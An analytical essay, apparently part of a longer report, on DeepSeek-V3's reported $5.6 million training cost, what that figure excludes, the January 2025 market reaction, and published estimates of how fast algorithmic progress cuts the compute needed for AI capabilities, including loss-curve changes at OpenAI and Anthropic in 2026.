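DeepSeek wrote directly below its total that the costs cover "only the official training" and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to see what it contributes.) The figure is a final-run cost, meaning the price of the compute in the one training run that produced the model. It also excludes failed runs, salaries and hardware purchases. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* blames the misreading of the figure mainly on the general public, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusions.

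Buying the hardware alone would cost several times the reported training cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, values a reported 50,000 chips of the H100's generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would cost about $41 million. The count of 50,000 comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 either, because High-Flyer also uses these chips for trading, DeepSeek needs them to serve its customers, and the V3 run occupied about 4% of them for two months.

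Failed runs seem to have added little to the cost of the final stage, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. The cost of the earlier research is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on R&D compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they went public. If DeepSeek's proportions were similar, V3's final run would imply between $25 million and $58 million of R&D compute. This is a rough estimate because the ratios have wide error bars and V3 reuses research that DeepSeek did for earlier models.

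Staff costs are additional. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 employees, with reported offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. Even at an average salary of $100,000, annual payroll would be $15 million.

| What one counts | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's hours at $2 |
| Buying the 2,048 chips | about $41 million | Amodei's value for 50,000 chips |
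| Research and development compute | $25 million to $58 million | ratios from Denain and Wu |
| All servers, shared with High-Flyer | $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run | Patel and colleagues |

### Where the savings came from

DeepSeek did not publish a breakdown of how much each technique saved, but the design shows what each one does.

The largest saving comes from the mixture of experts. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, the part of the network that holds most of the parameters consists of 257 smaller networks, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router scores the other 256 for each token and sends it to the best eight. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion on any one token, so its training takes an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need. The true saving is smaller, since a dense model that large would presumably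 predict text better. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest idle. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty to the training loss, which lowers quality. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a routing bias that falls slightly when the expert is overloaded and rises when it is underused.

Multi-head latent attention made V3 much cheaper to run but probably had little effect on the reported training cost of $5.576 million. As a model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. V3 stores a compressed version of this data and expands it when needed. It keeps 576 numbers per token in each layer, while plain attention of the same shape would keep 32,768. Most developers had already adopted methods that store less than plain attention, but Epoch AI notes that those methods usually reduce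 quality somewhat. V3's compression requires extra arithmetic, particularly in long texts.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and reduces memory use. An 8-bit number covers a narrow range, and one extreme value can ruin the precision of all the numbers scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups and added partial results at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. Patel and colleagues write that leading American laboratories had been training in 8-bit for some time, so DeepSeek's contribution was partly publishing a working recipe.

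With multi-token prediction, the model learns more from each token of text. During training, an extra module predicts the token after next, and its errors count towards the loss at a weight of 0.3, later 0.1. After training, DeepSeek can discard the module or use it to generate text faster. The method adds a little compute and improves quality, so DeepSeek gets a better model for about the same money.

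The remaining work concerned communication between chips, the H800's weakest point. DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, so tokens had to travel between chips in almost every layer. Epoch AI estimates that sending tokens to their experts over the slower network would have taken about 11 days, and that the return trips and the backward pass could have made communication alone take longer than the whole run. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because chips within a server exchange data about three times as fast as chips in different ones. It also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic, and scheduled the traffic to overlap with calculation on another batch. The chips still reached only 23% of their peak, which led Epoch AI to remark that the puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

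### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Meta reports 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available American model of 2024. This is 11 times V3's total and would cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the two numbers and concludes that better algorithms could keep raising capabilities even if compute stopped growing.

Most of the elevenfold gap comes from V3 using fewer parameters on each token. Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly the same as DeepSeek, but Llama 3.1 405B is dense and uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3. Dividing each model's training operations by its GPU-hours gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour for both. So DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and communication schedule let a mixture of experts on restricted chips run about as efficiently as a dense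 model on unrestricted ones.

The GPU-hours aren't directly comparable. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other GPUs at less than half the speed, so an H800-hour accomplishes less when training depends on communication between GPUs. DeepSeek also finished V3 five months after Meta released Llama 3.1, so it could draw on five more months of published methods. V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond and Llama 3.1 scored 50.7%, but each company ran its own tests with its own prompts.

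Comparing V3 with Meta's models also exaggerates its efficiency gains. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 7 million GPU-hours, two and a half times V3's total, yet Epoch AI judges that the Llama 3 models of that size perform significantly worse than V3. It attributes the difference to architectural improvements that Meta had not adopted. If the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B measured the field's rate of progress, an elevenfold saving in five months would mean that the GPU-hours required were falling more than 300-fold a year, which is implausible.

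### The reaction in January 2025

DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure about a month before it released R1, the reasoning model it had built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's free assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% and it lost $593 billion in market value, according to a Reuters story in The Kathmandu Post, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). Bloomberg put the loss at $589 billion in a story carried by The Edge Singapore. By either count, it was the largest one-day loss by any company on Wall Street. It was more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value*.

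Shares in electricity and data-centre equipment companies fell along with Nvidia's, which shows that investors had been assuming strong demand from AI for both. The electricity suppliers Vistra and Constellation Energy lost 28% and 21%, and Vertiv, which builds equipment for data centres, lost 30%. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that if DeepSeek really had a better product, it could disrupt the story that had driven markets for two years, and that demand for chips, power and large data centres might be lower.

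Officials had made a similar assumption. President Trump had announced a $500 billion private plan for AI infrastructure days earlier. The Hill reported that Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call but also a possible benefit, since "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less". Meyer (2025), in Fortune, thought the administration had been as blindsided as investors. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) describes the belief that developing AI takes many billions of dollars as apparently shattered.

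By 28 January, Bank of America had called the $5.58 million figure "misleading" because it omitted research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University that had written about V3 before the panic, reports that the shares had mostly recovered by 20 February.

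### R1's own bill

News reports in January 2025 often gave V3's cost as R1's, although DeepSeek had not yet published a cost for R1. It did so on 17 September, in material accompanying the Nature paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) preprint breaks down R1's total of $294,000, again at $2 per H800 hour. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 512 chips for 198 hours, at a cost of $202,000. Creating examples for fine-tuning cost $10,000. Training R1 itself took the same chips another 80 hours, at a cost of $82,000.

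The total for R1 covers only the last stage of a longer process. It excludes the roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. It also excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. A Reuters story carried by CTV News describes R1's training as 80 hours on 512 chips, but that is only the last part and would cost $82,000.

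Outside estimates had been too high. In January 2025 Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million, but warned that this could be wrong because it had to assume, from earlier work, how many solutions DeepSeek generated per training step. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek withheld R1's compute to avoid revealing a larger fleet of chips than its public image suggested. If the published hours are right, R1's reinforcement learning needed only a quarter as many chips as V3's pretraining, for less than two weeks. The fleet may be as large as SemiAnalysis estimates, but R1's training isn't evidence of that.

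### Did DeepSeek break the trend?

The claim that DeepSeek-V3 upset forecasts combines four premises: V3 matched the best American models, those models had cost billions, the cost of a given ability normally falls slowly, and a cheaper model means the industry will need fewer chips.

The premise about quality is partly true. DeepSeek's own tests compare V3 with the GPT-4o of May 2024 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024:

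| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.2% | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9% | 65.0% | 59.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8% | 50.8% | 42.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 16.0% | 39.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 28.4% | 24.9% |

V3 led in competition mathematics, partly because its post-training used solutions from an early R1 model. It trailed Claude at software work, and both Claude and GPT-4o at factual recall. V3 was level with the ordinary chat models of 2024, but OpenAI had by then released o1 and announced o3, so it was behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories. Amodei wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older.

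The billions compared with DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost are company budgets, not the cost of training a single model. Amodei puts the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost around 5 times as much to train as DeepSeek-V3, not several hundred times as much. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. The comparable figure for DeepSeek is its whole research budget, which it hasn't published.

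The remaining gap has to be measured against the usual fall in costs. If the cost of a given ability falls threefold a year, then over 18 months it falls by a factor of 3^1.5 ≈ 5.2, and a model that matches one 18 months older should cost about a fifth as much. The expected discount depends heavily on the assumed rate and the age gap:

| Annual fall in cost | 7 months behind | 10 months behind | 18 months behind |
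|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 4 times | 2.2 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 6 times | 2.8 | 4.5 | 14.7 |

Amodei assumes that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about 4 each year. He puts the gap between Sonnet and V3 at seven to ten months, so matching Sonnet should have cost 2.2 to 3.2 times less. V3's fivefold saving would beat that trend if V3 were as good as Sonnet. Amodei argues that it was not, and estimates that DeepSeek would have needed twice the compute to reach Sonnet's level. That doubles the expected saving to between 4.5 and 6.3 times, a range that includes V3's. Amodei's own figure is 8, because he rounds the gap up to about a year, and he concludes that DeepSeek was on trend "at best".

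The argument uses that factor of two, and there are reasons to be careful with it. Amodei runs a competitor, was arguing for tighter export controls on China, offers the factor as a judgement without a measurement, and gives Sonnet's cost only to the nearest few tens of millions. But an error in the factor would change the conclusion little. At 4 times a year, a factor of two is half a year of progress, so if Amodei is wrong and V3 fully matched Sonnet, DeepSeek reached that cost about six months early. That is a smaller shift than the ten months a forecaster would get from a fourfold gain in training efficiency, and far too small to justify repricing the whole industry.

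So far, cheaper models have increased demand for chips rather than reduced it. Amodei argues that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend as much as before or more to train better models, because better models are so valuable. Patel and colleagues reported at the end of January that demand from DeepSeek's models was already pushing up the rental price of H100s. Six months later xAI released Grok 4, which took roughly 150 times as much compute to train as V3.

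The surprise in January 2025 came mostly from people who hadn't been following the fall in costs and who mistook the cost of the final training run for the company's total spending. V3's cost was in line with what specialists already expected, whereas Kaplan's exponent had misled specialists who knew the literature. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report also listed what its total excluded, right beside the figure.

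### A Chinese laboratory, under export controls, in public

Amodei concedes in his essay that the event was new in one respect, because the first company to demonstrate the expected reduction in cost was Chinese. It used chips that the US government had designed its rules to limit, and it published the model's parameters and an unusually detailed account of its methods. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy the improvements almost immediately.

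People still disagree about whether the export controls contributed to the result. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Amodei denies that they were the main cause, arguing that DeepSeek had a large fleet of chips and was not much more constrained than American companies. The comparison with Llama suggests that both views are partly right. The limits on the H800's links between chips prompted the work on communication, but the large saving came from the mixture of experts, which helps on any chip.

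DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that "money has never been the problem" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Which chips DeepSeek had is still disputed. Nvidia said DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, which companies could sell to China until October 2023, while US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had also obtained large volumes of H100s after the controls began. The dispute doesn't change V3's reported GPU hours, but it matters to anyone who uses V3 to judge how well the controls work.

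### Catching up and leading

Reaching an ability first costs more than reaching it a year later. The leader pays for the final run and for the search that precedes it, most of which goes into ideas that don't work. A follower starts with part of that search already done. Denain and Wu list several ways this happens: ideas spread through papers and rumours, followers train on text from leading models or study how those models behave, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. The follower's final run is also cheaper, because chips and methods have improved since the leader's.

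If this were the full explanation, followers would spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% is consistent with that, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. DeepSeek also wasn't purely a follower, since it invented latent attention, which took a team several months. It benefited more clearly from following with R1, which matched o1's results on most shared benchmarks four months after OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reasoning training worked.

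So V3's cost is good evidence about how cheaply a capable second group can reach the previous year's level. Forecasters need that number to predict how fast abilities will spread to other companies and countries. But V3's cost gives very little information about the leaders' research budgets, which forecasters need to predict when someone will first reach a new level.

In early 2025, the analysts who thought V3 was on trend also expected Chinese laboratories to fall further behind. Amodei called the moment a temporary "crossover point", at which several companies could build good reasoning models because nobody had yet spent much on reinforcement learning. He expected this to end quickly and the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. Patel and colleagues likewise expected DeepSeek to take longer to match future American models.

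The gap in spending has stayed wide. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between $140 million and $220 million on research compute over a year, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. But the gap in ability seems not to have widened. Ivanov's study of open-weight reasoning models implies that the best of them gained roughly 14 ECI points a year between January 2025 and July 2026, about the same rate as the frontier. Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, and a benchmark index may miss differences in practical use. On this measure, though, the followers were still keeping pace a year and a half after forecasts that they would fall behind.

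Learning from the leaders' models may explain how they did so on much smaller budgets. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A forecaster who projects the lag from chips alone ignores this kind of learning, and a leader that prevented it could increase the lag even if neither side's compute changed.

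## How large algorithmic gains are and how smoothly they arrive

Whether DeepSeek-V3 was on trend depended on how fast the compute needed for a given ability normally falls, and plausible answers ranged from a factor of three to a factor of six per year. Forecasters need the same rate to predict ability from a compute budget. Researchers have estimated it in several ways, with central values between about two and six, some with very wide margins of error. Forecasters also need to know how evenly the gains arrive, because they can extrapolate a steady rate from past results but not a rate set by a few big inventions.

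### Measuring a better method in compute

The compute-equivalent gain puts improvements in method in a common unit, though some raise exam scores and others lower loss. Davidson, Denain and colleagues define it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* as C′/C, where C is the compute spent on the new method and C′ is the compute the old method would need to get the same result.

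One can also pick a target loss and compare what each method needs to reach it. Take an invented old method whose loss above the floor (the part that training can reduce) is C^(−0.1), with C in units of 10²⁰ FLOP. A new method lowers that loss by 13% at every budget, to 0.87 × C^(−0.1). For a target of 0.5 above the floor, the old method needs

(1/0.5)^10 = 1,024 units,

and the new one needs

(0.87/0.5)^10 ≈ 254 units.

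The gain is 1,024/254, or about 4. A 13% improvement is worth four times the compute because the curves are so flat, which also makes the result sensitive to the slope. With an exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.1, the same 13% would be worth only 3.2 times the compute.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a reference year. A laboratory that uses 254 units of compute with the new method has the same effective compute as one that uses about 1,024 with the old. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the actual compute behind leading language models grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, and that better methods multiplied effective compute by about another 22,000, for a total rise of about 22 billion-fold. They warn that no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold.

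### Why small tests mislead

In the example the gain is 4 at every scale, but a new method can also change the slope of the curve. Suppose another new method has a loss above the floor of C^(−0.125), and compare the compute that all three need:

| Target loss above the floor | Old method | Lower curve | Gain | Steeper curve | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.8 |
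| 0.8 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 254 | 4 | 256 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 9,537 | 2,369 | 4 | 1,526 | 6.3 |

The steeper method does slightly worse than the old one at the smallest budget but is the best of the three at the largest, so a researcher who tested it only at the smallest budget would drop it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT looked for this pattern in real models. They compared transformers with the LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gain extrapolates to about 77 times at 2017 compute budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. Most other changes of the period, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each cut the compute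 needed by less than a factor of 2, with little sign that the gain depended on scale.

The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that careful tuning might narrow the gap. Porian's corrections to Kaplan's exponent show how much tuning at small scale can change a slope.

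Small tests can also exaggerate a gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and six years of better architectures, optimizers and settings as much as using 3.7 times. But a small model has little spare capacity, so the quality of its text matters a lot, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. The model-side changes probably matter more than the 3.7 figure suggests, because many of them keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

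The choice of scale also affects how a company measures its own progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A laboratory trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. It estimates from its 2025 curve that the old method would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, and reports a gain of about 3. If it had instead trained with the new method at the 2025 budget, the old method would have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5. The larger figure suits a forecast in which compute keeps growing, and the smaller one suits a forecast in which compute stays fixed. Davidson thinks the difference is small for a company that repeats the measurement every few months, but the LSTM comparison shows that it can be enormous over a decade.

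### Estimates of the yearly rate

The oldest widely cited figure comes from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a model to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, growing about 1.7-fold a year. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

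Ho and colleagues collected about 230 language model results published between 2012 and 2023 on three standard text collections. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to these results, multiplying model size and training text each by a factor that grows exponentially with publication date. They used the fitted growth rates to estimate how much less of each resource later models needed to reach the same loss. The compute required halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year.

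The two main weaknesses of this estimate are that it doesn't separate better data from better use of data, and that good methods and big budgets tended to arrive together. Gundlach's team cites work by Whitfill suggesting that correcting for this overlap could cut the total gain about tenfold. Over nine years, even that would lower the rate only from about 3 times a year to 2.4. The team's own reconstruction finds a total gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year.

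Both figures are now history. They end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so they leave out everything that o1 brought in. The most recent broad estimate is Epoch AI's, from December 2025, and it starts from benchmark scores instead of loss. Epoch AI first combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. It then needed to know how much of the rise came from compute alone. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models by one recipe at several sizes, so the slope within a generation shows the effect of compute with method held fixed. On average the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. After allowing for compute, the best models still gained 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain from method was

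e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The range is 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because the slope is uncertain. The estimate is 5 times a year from the first Llama generation, 4 from Llama 2 and 20 from Llama 3.1. Epoch AI is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but doesn't know what is wrong with it. The central value still fits the overall trend. With compute growing fivefold a year, scale adds 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 a year to the best score and method adds 0.30, which together are close to the observed rise of 0.55 a year.

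Part of that sixfold rate comes from extra inference compute, because the calculation counts only training compute. When a reasoning model scores higher by using more compute on each answer, the gain is counted as a better method. Epoch AI also had too little data to test whether better methods help equally at every scale. It assumed they do, but the LSTM comparison suggests otherwise.

The yearly rates compare as follows:

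| Estimate | Period | What later models had to match | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | accuracy of an image classifier | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | pretraining loss | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | pretraining loss, extrapolated from small models | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | easy benchmarks, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9 |
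| Epoch AI | to 2025 | combined benchmark score | 6 (1 to 50) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, reports close agreement among three independent sources, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8 months comes from loss on old text collections, the 6 months from Amodei's guess, and the 7½ months from falling prices for open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. These could easily have different true values, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

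This uncertainty affects the forecast arrival date of an ability. Suppose the ability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and actual compute grows fivefold a year. It arrives in 3 years if better methods bring a further twofold gain each year, and in just over 2 years if the gain is sixfold. Across Epoch AI's whole range for that gain, the wait runs from 15 months to 4.3 years.

None of these rates covers the gains a developer can add to a finished model. For those, Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques published up to 2023 and looked for larger models that still did worse without them. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine. On factual and arithmetic tests it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Their other results include:

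| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a second model | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | none |
| The same, with a majority vote | over 6 in science, over 2,000 in mathematics | at least 16 to 64 times |

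The last two rows are the Minerva techniques, and the figure of 2,000 helps to explain why the MATH forecast failed so badly. Someone who assumed that scores would rise only with training compute would have expected such a gain to take more than a thousandfold increase. But the gains are narrow, since a majority vote on mathematics problems doesn't make a model 2,000 times better at anything else. Multiplying the rows can also overstate the combined gain. In Gundlach's pretraining experiments, the separate gains from a set of changes multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but together the changes gave 7.9. For reasoning training as a whole, the same paper cites Ho and Berg's estimate that it is worth about 10 times the pretraining compute, at a much higher cost per answer.

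### The case for extrapolating anyway

People who defend trend lines can accept all four episodes and still argue that they do little harm to forecasts, because the lines already include the effects of past changes in method. Researchers publish many improvements, most of them small, and small independent gains average out to a nearly constant rate. On this view, extending the line already allows for next year's inventions, even though the forecaster doesn't know what they will be.

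The averaging works better when there are more steps. Suppose methods improve sixfold in a typical year, through equal-sized improvements that arrive at random. With 100 improvements a year, most years would bring a gain of 5 to 7.2 times. With only two a year, most years would bring a gain of 1.7 to 21 times, and about one year in seven would bring no gain at all. So the defence depends on the trend having been steady, consisting of many small steps, and continuing at the same rate.

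The evidence for steady progress is mixed. Ho and colleagues split their data at each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn and compared the rates of progress before and after. The rates differed markedly only for the split at 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They didn't consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, but their method can detect only large changes, and it starts from a formula that assumes smooth exponential progress.

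Epoch AI's method estimates that the slope of benchmark scores rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just under the twofold increase the method counts as an acceleration. The method also produces many false positives, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. A straight line fitted in early September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores, a small error compared with that of the MATH forecast.

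A smooth frontier can also hide jumps at individual companies, such as the speed-up at OpenAI and the later one at Anthropic. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread of posts, suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had got a year earlier. If so, the overall trend stayed straight after 2024 partly because Anthropic happened to catch up when the trend needed it, and there may not be another company in that position next time.

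The evidence for many small steps is weaker, at least in pretraining. In the MIT reconstruction, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, and adding the change from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's raises the share to 88%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress looks "more punctuated than smooth". Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to only 7.2 times as much compute (range 3.3 to 46), or about a fifth of all gains since 2014. Most of the disagreement comes from how the two groups treat scale. Ho's team modelled the transformer as a proportional cut in loss, whose value hardly changes with compute, while the MIT group let the scaling slopes differ and extrapolated the difference. The Patel and Han results fit the idea of many small steps better, since their largest gain came from a series of improved text collections,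 but their method samples only one recipe and one collection a year.

If a few inventions produced most of the gains, growth in compute may explain why the trend is still smooth. In the invented example, a developer who switches once to the steeper curve and then raises compute fivefold a year would see its gain over the old method grow by about 50% a year (5^0.25 ≈ 1.5) without any further ideas. Gundlach's team makes the same point about recent transformers, whose efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to the LSTM but is a constant 2 times that of an ordinary modern transformer.

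If much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from old inventions that help more at larger scale, a slowdown in compute spending would slow algorithmic progress too, and a forecaster who treats the two as separate trends would be too optimistic. Patel and Han raise a similar worry about data, because developers can only filter a fixed stock of text so many times, and it is unclear how far synthetic text can extend it. Automated research could instead speed up progress. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that AI systems could find by running tests.

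### The break of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In the fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how the lines are drawn. On the central fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, nearly twice as much as in the three years before February.

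OpenAI's curve got steeper, whereas steady growth in compute and methods should have flattened it. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a third of the reducible loss. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, loss should fall each year by a little over half as much as it did the year before.

A rival explanation of the steepening is more ordinary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the steepening coincides with a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining over those two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated improvements together and then train progressively larger models on computing power it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough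 time for this, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show GPT-5.5 scoring about the same as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. This supports gw, because it means that some of OpenAI's progress in 2026 was toward a level that a larger and more expensive model had already reached.

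The two accounts lead to different forecasts, and nine months of data is too little to show which is right. If the new slope reflects faster research, loss should keep falling by about 0.156 a year. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, progress should slow once the backlog is used up, dropping back towards the average pace over the delay and the catch-up together. The fitted lines imply a total fall of about 0.16 from February 2024 to November 2026, or 0.06 a year.

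Apart from the small sample, one doubt about the measurement concerns tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a worry that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model that predicts the same text equally well gets a higher loss per token. If the new tokens were 5% longer, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old scale, a difference equal to two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. Failing to correct for this would make the early line too flat, but it would not explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

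Toby Ord objects that the sample consists of code and recent models train more heavily on code, so the chart may overstate general progress. Ivanov's results for open-weight models offer some reassurance. He measured the models' loss on web text, code and a mixture of other sources, corrected for tokenizers, and found that the three sets of figures were strongly correlated. His result about progress at fixed loss hardly changed with the kind of text. But he used three datasets for each kind and found that single datasets agreed less well, and the chart relies on a single dataset of one company's code.

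Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026, in Kaplan's article. Techkoll reports that METR's update finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. One difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect this if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic didn't, although a modest speed-up at both companies would suggest some common cause as well. The two companies used different test text, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

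### Loss and benchmark scores break at different times

Loss and benchmark scores give opposite answers about when progress sped up:

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | nearly flat | falling about seven times faster from February |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | falling | perhaps falling faster |
| Best ECI score | slope roughly doubled | no matching break |

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while post-training raised their scores. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the capability score in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis rose from 1.60 to 2.65, equivalent to about two years of progress at the frontier's usual rate. Kaplan still finds loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

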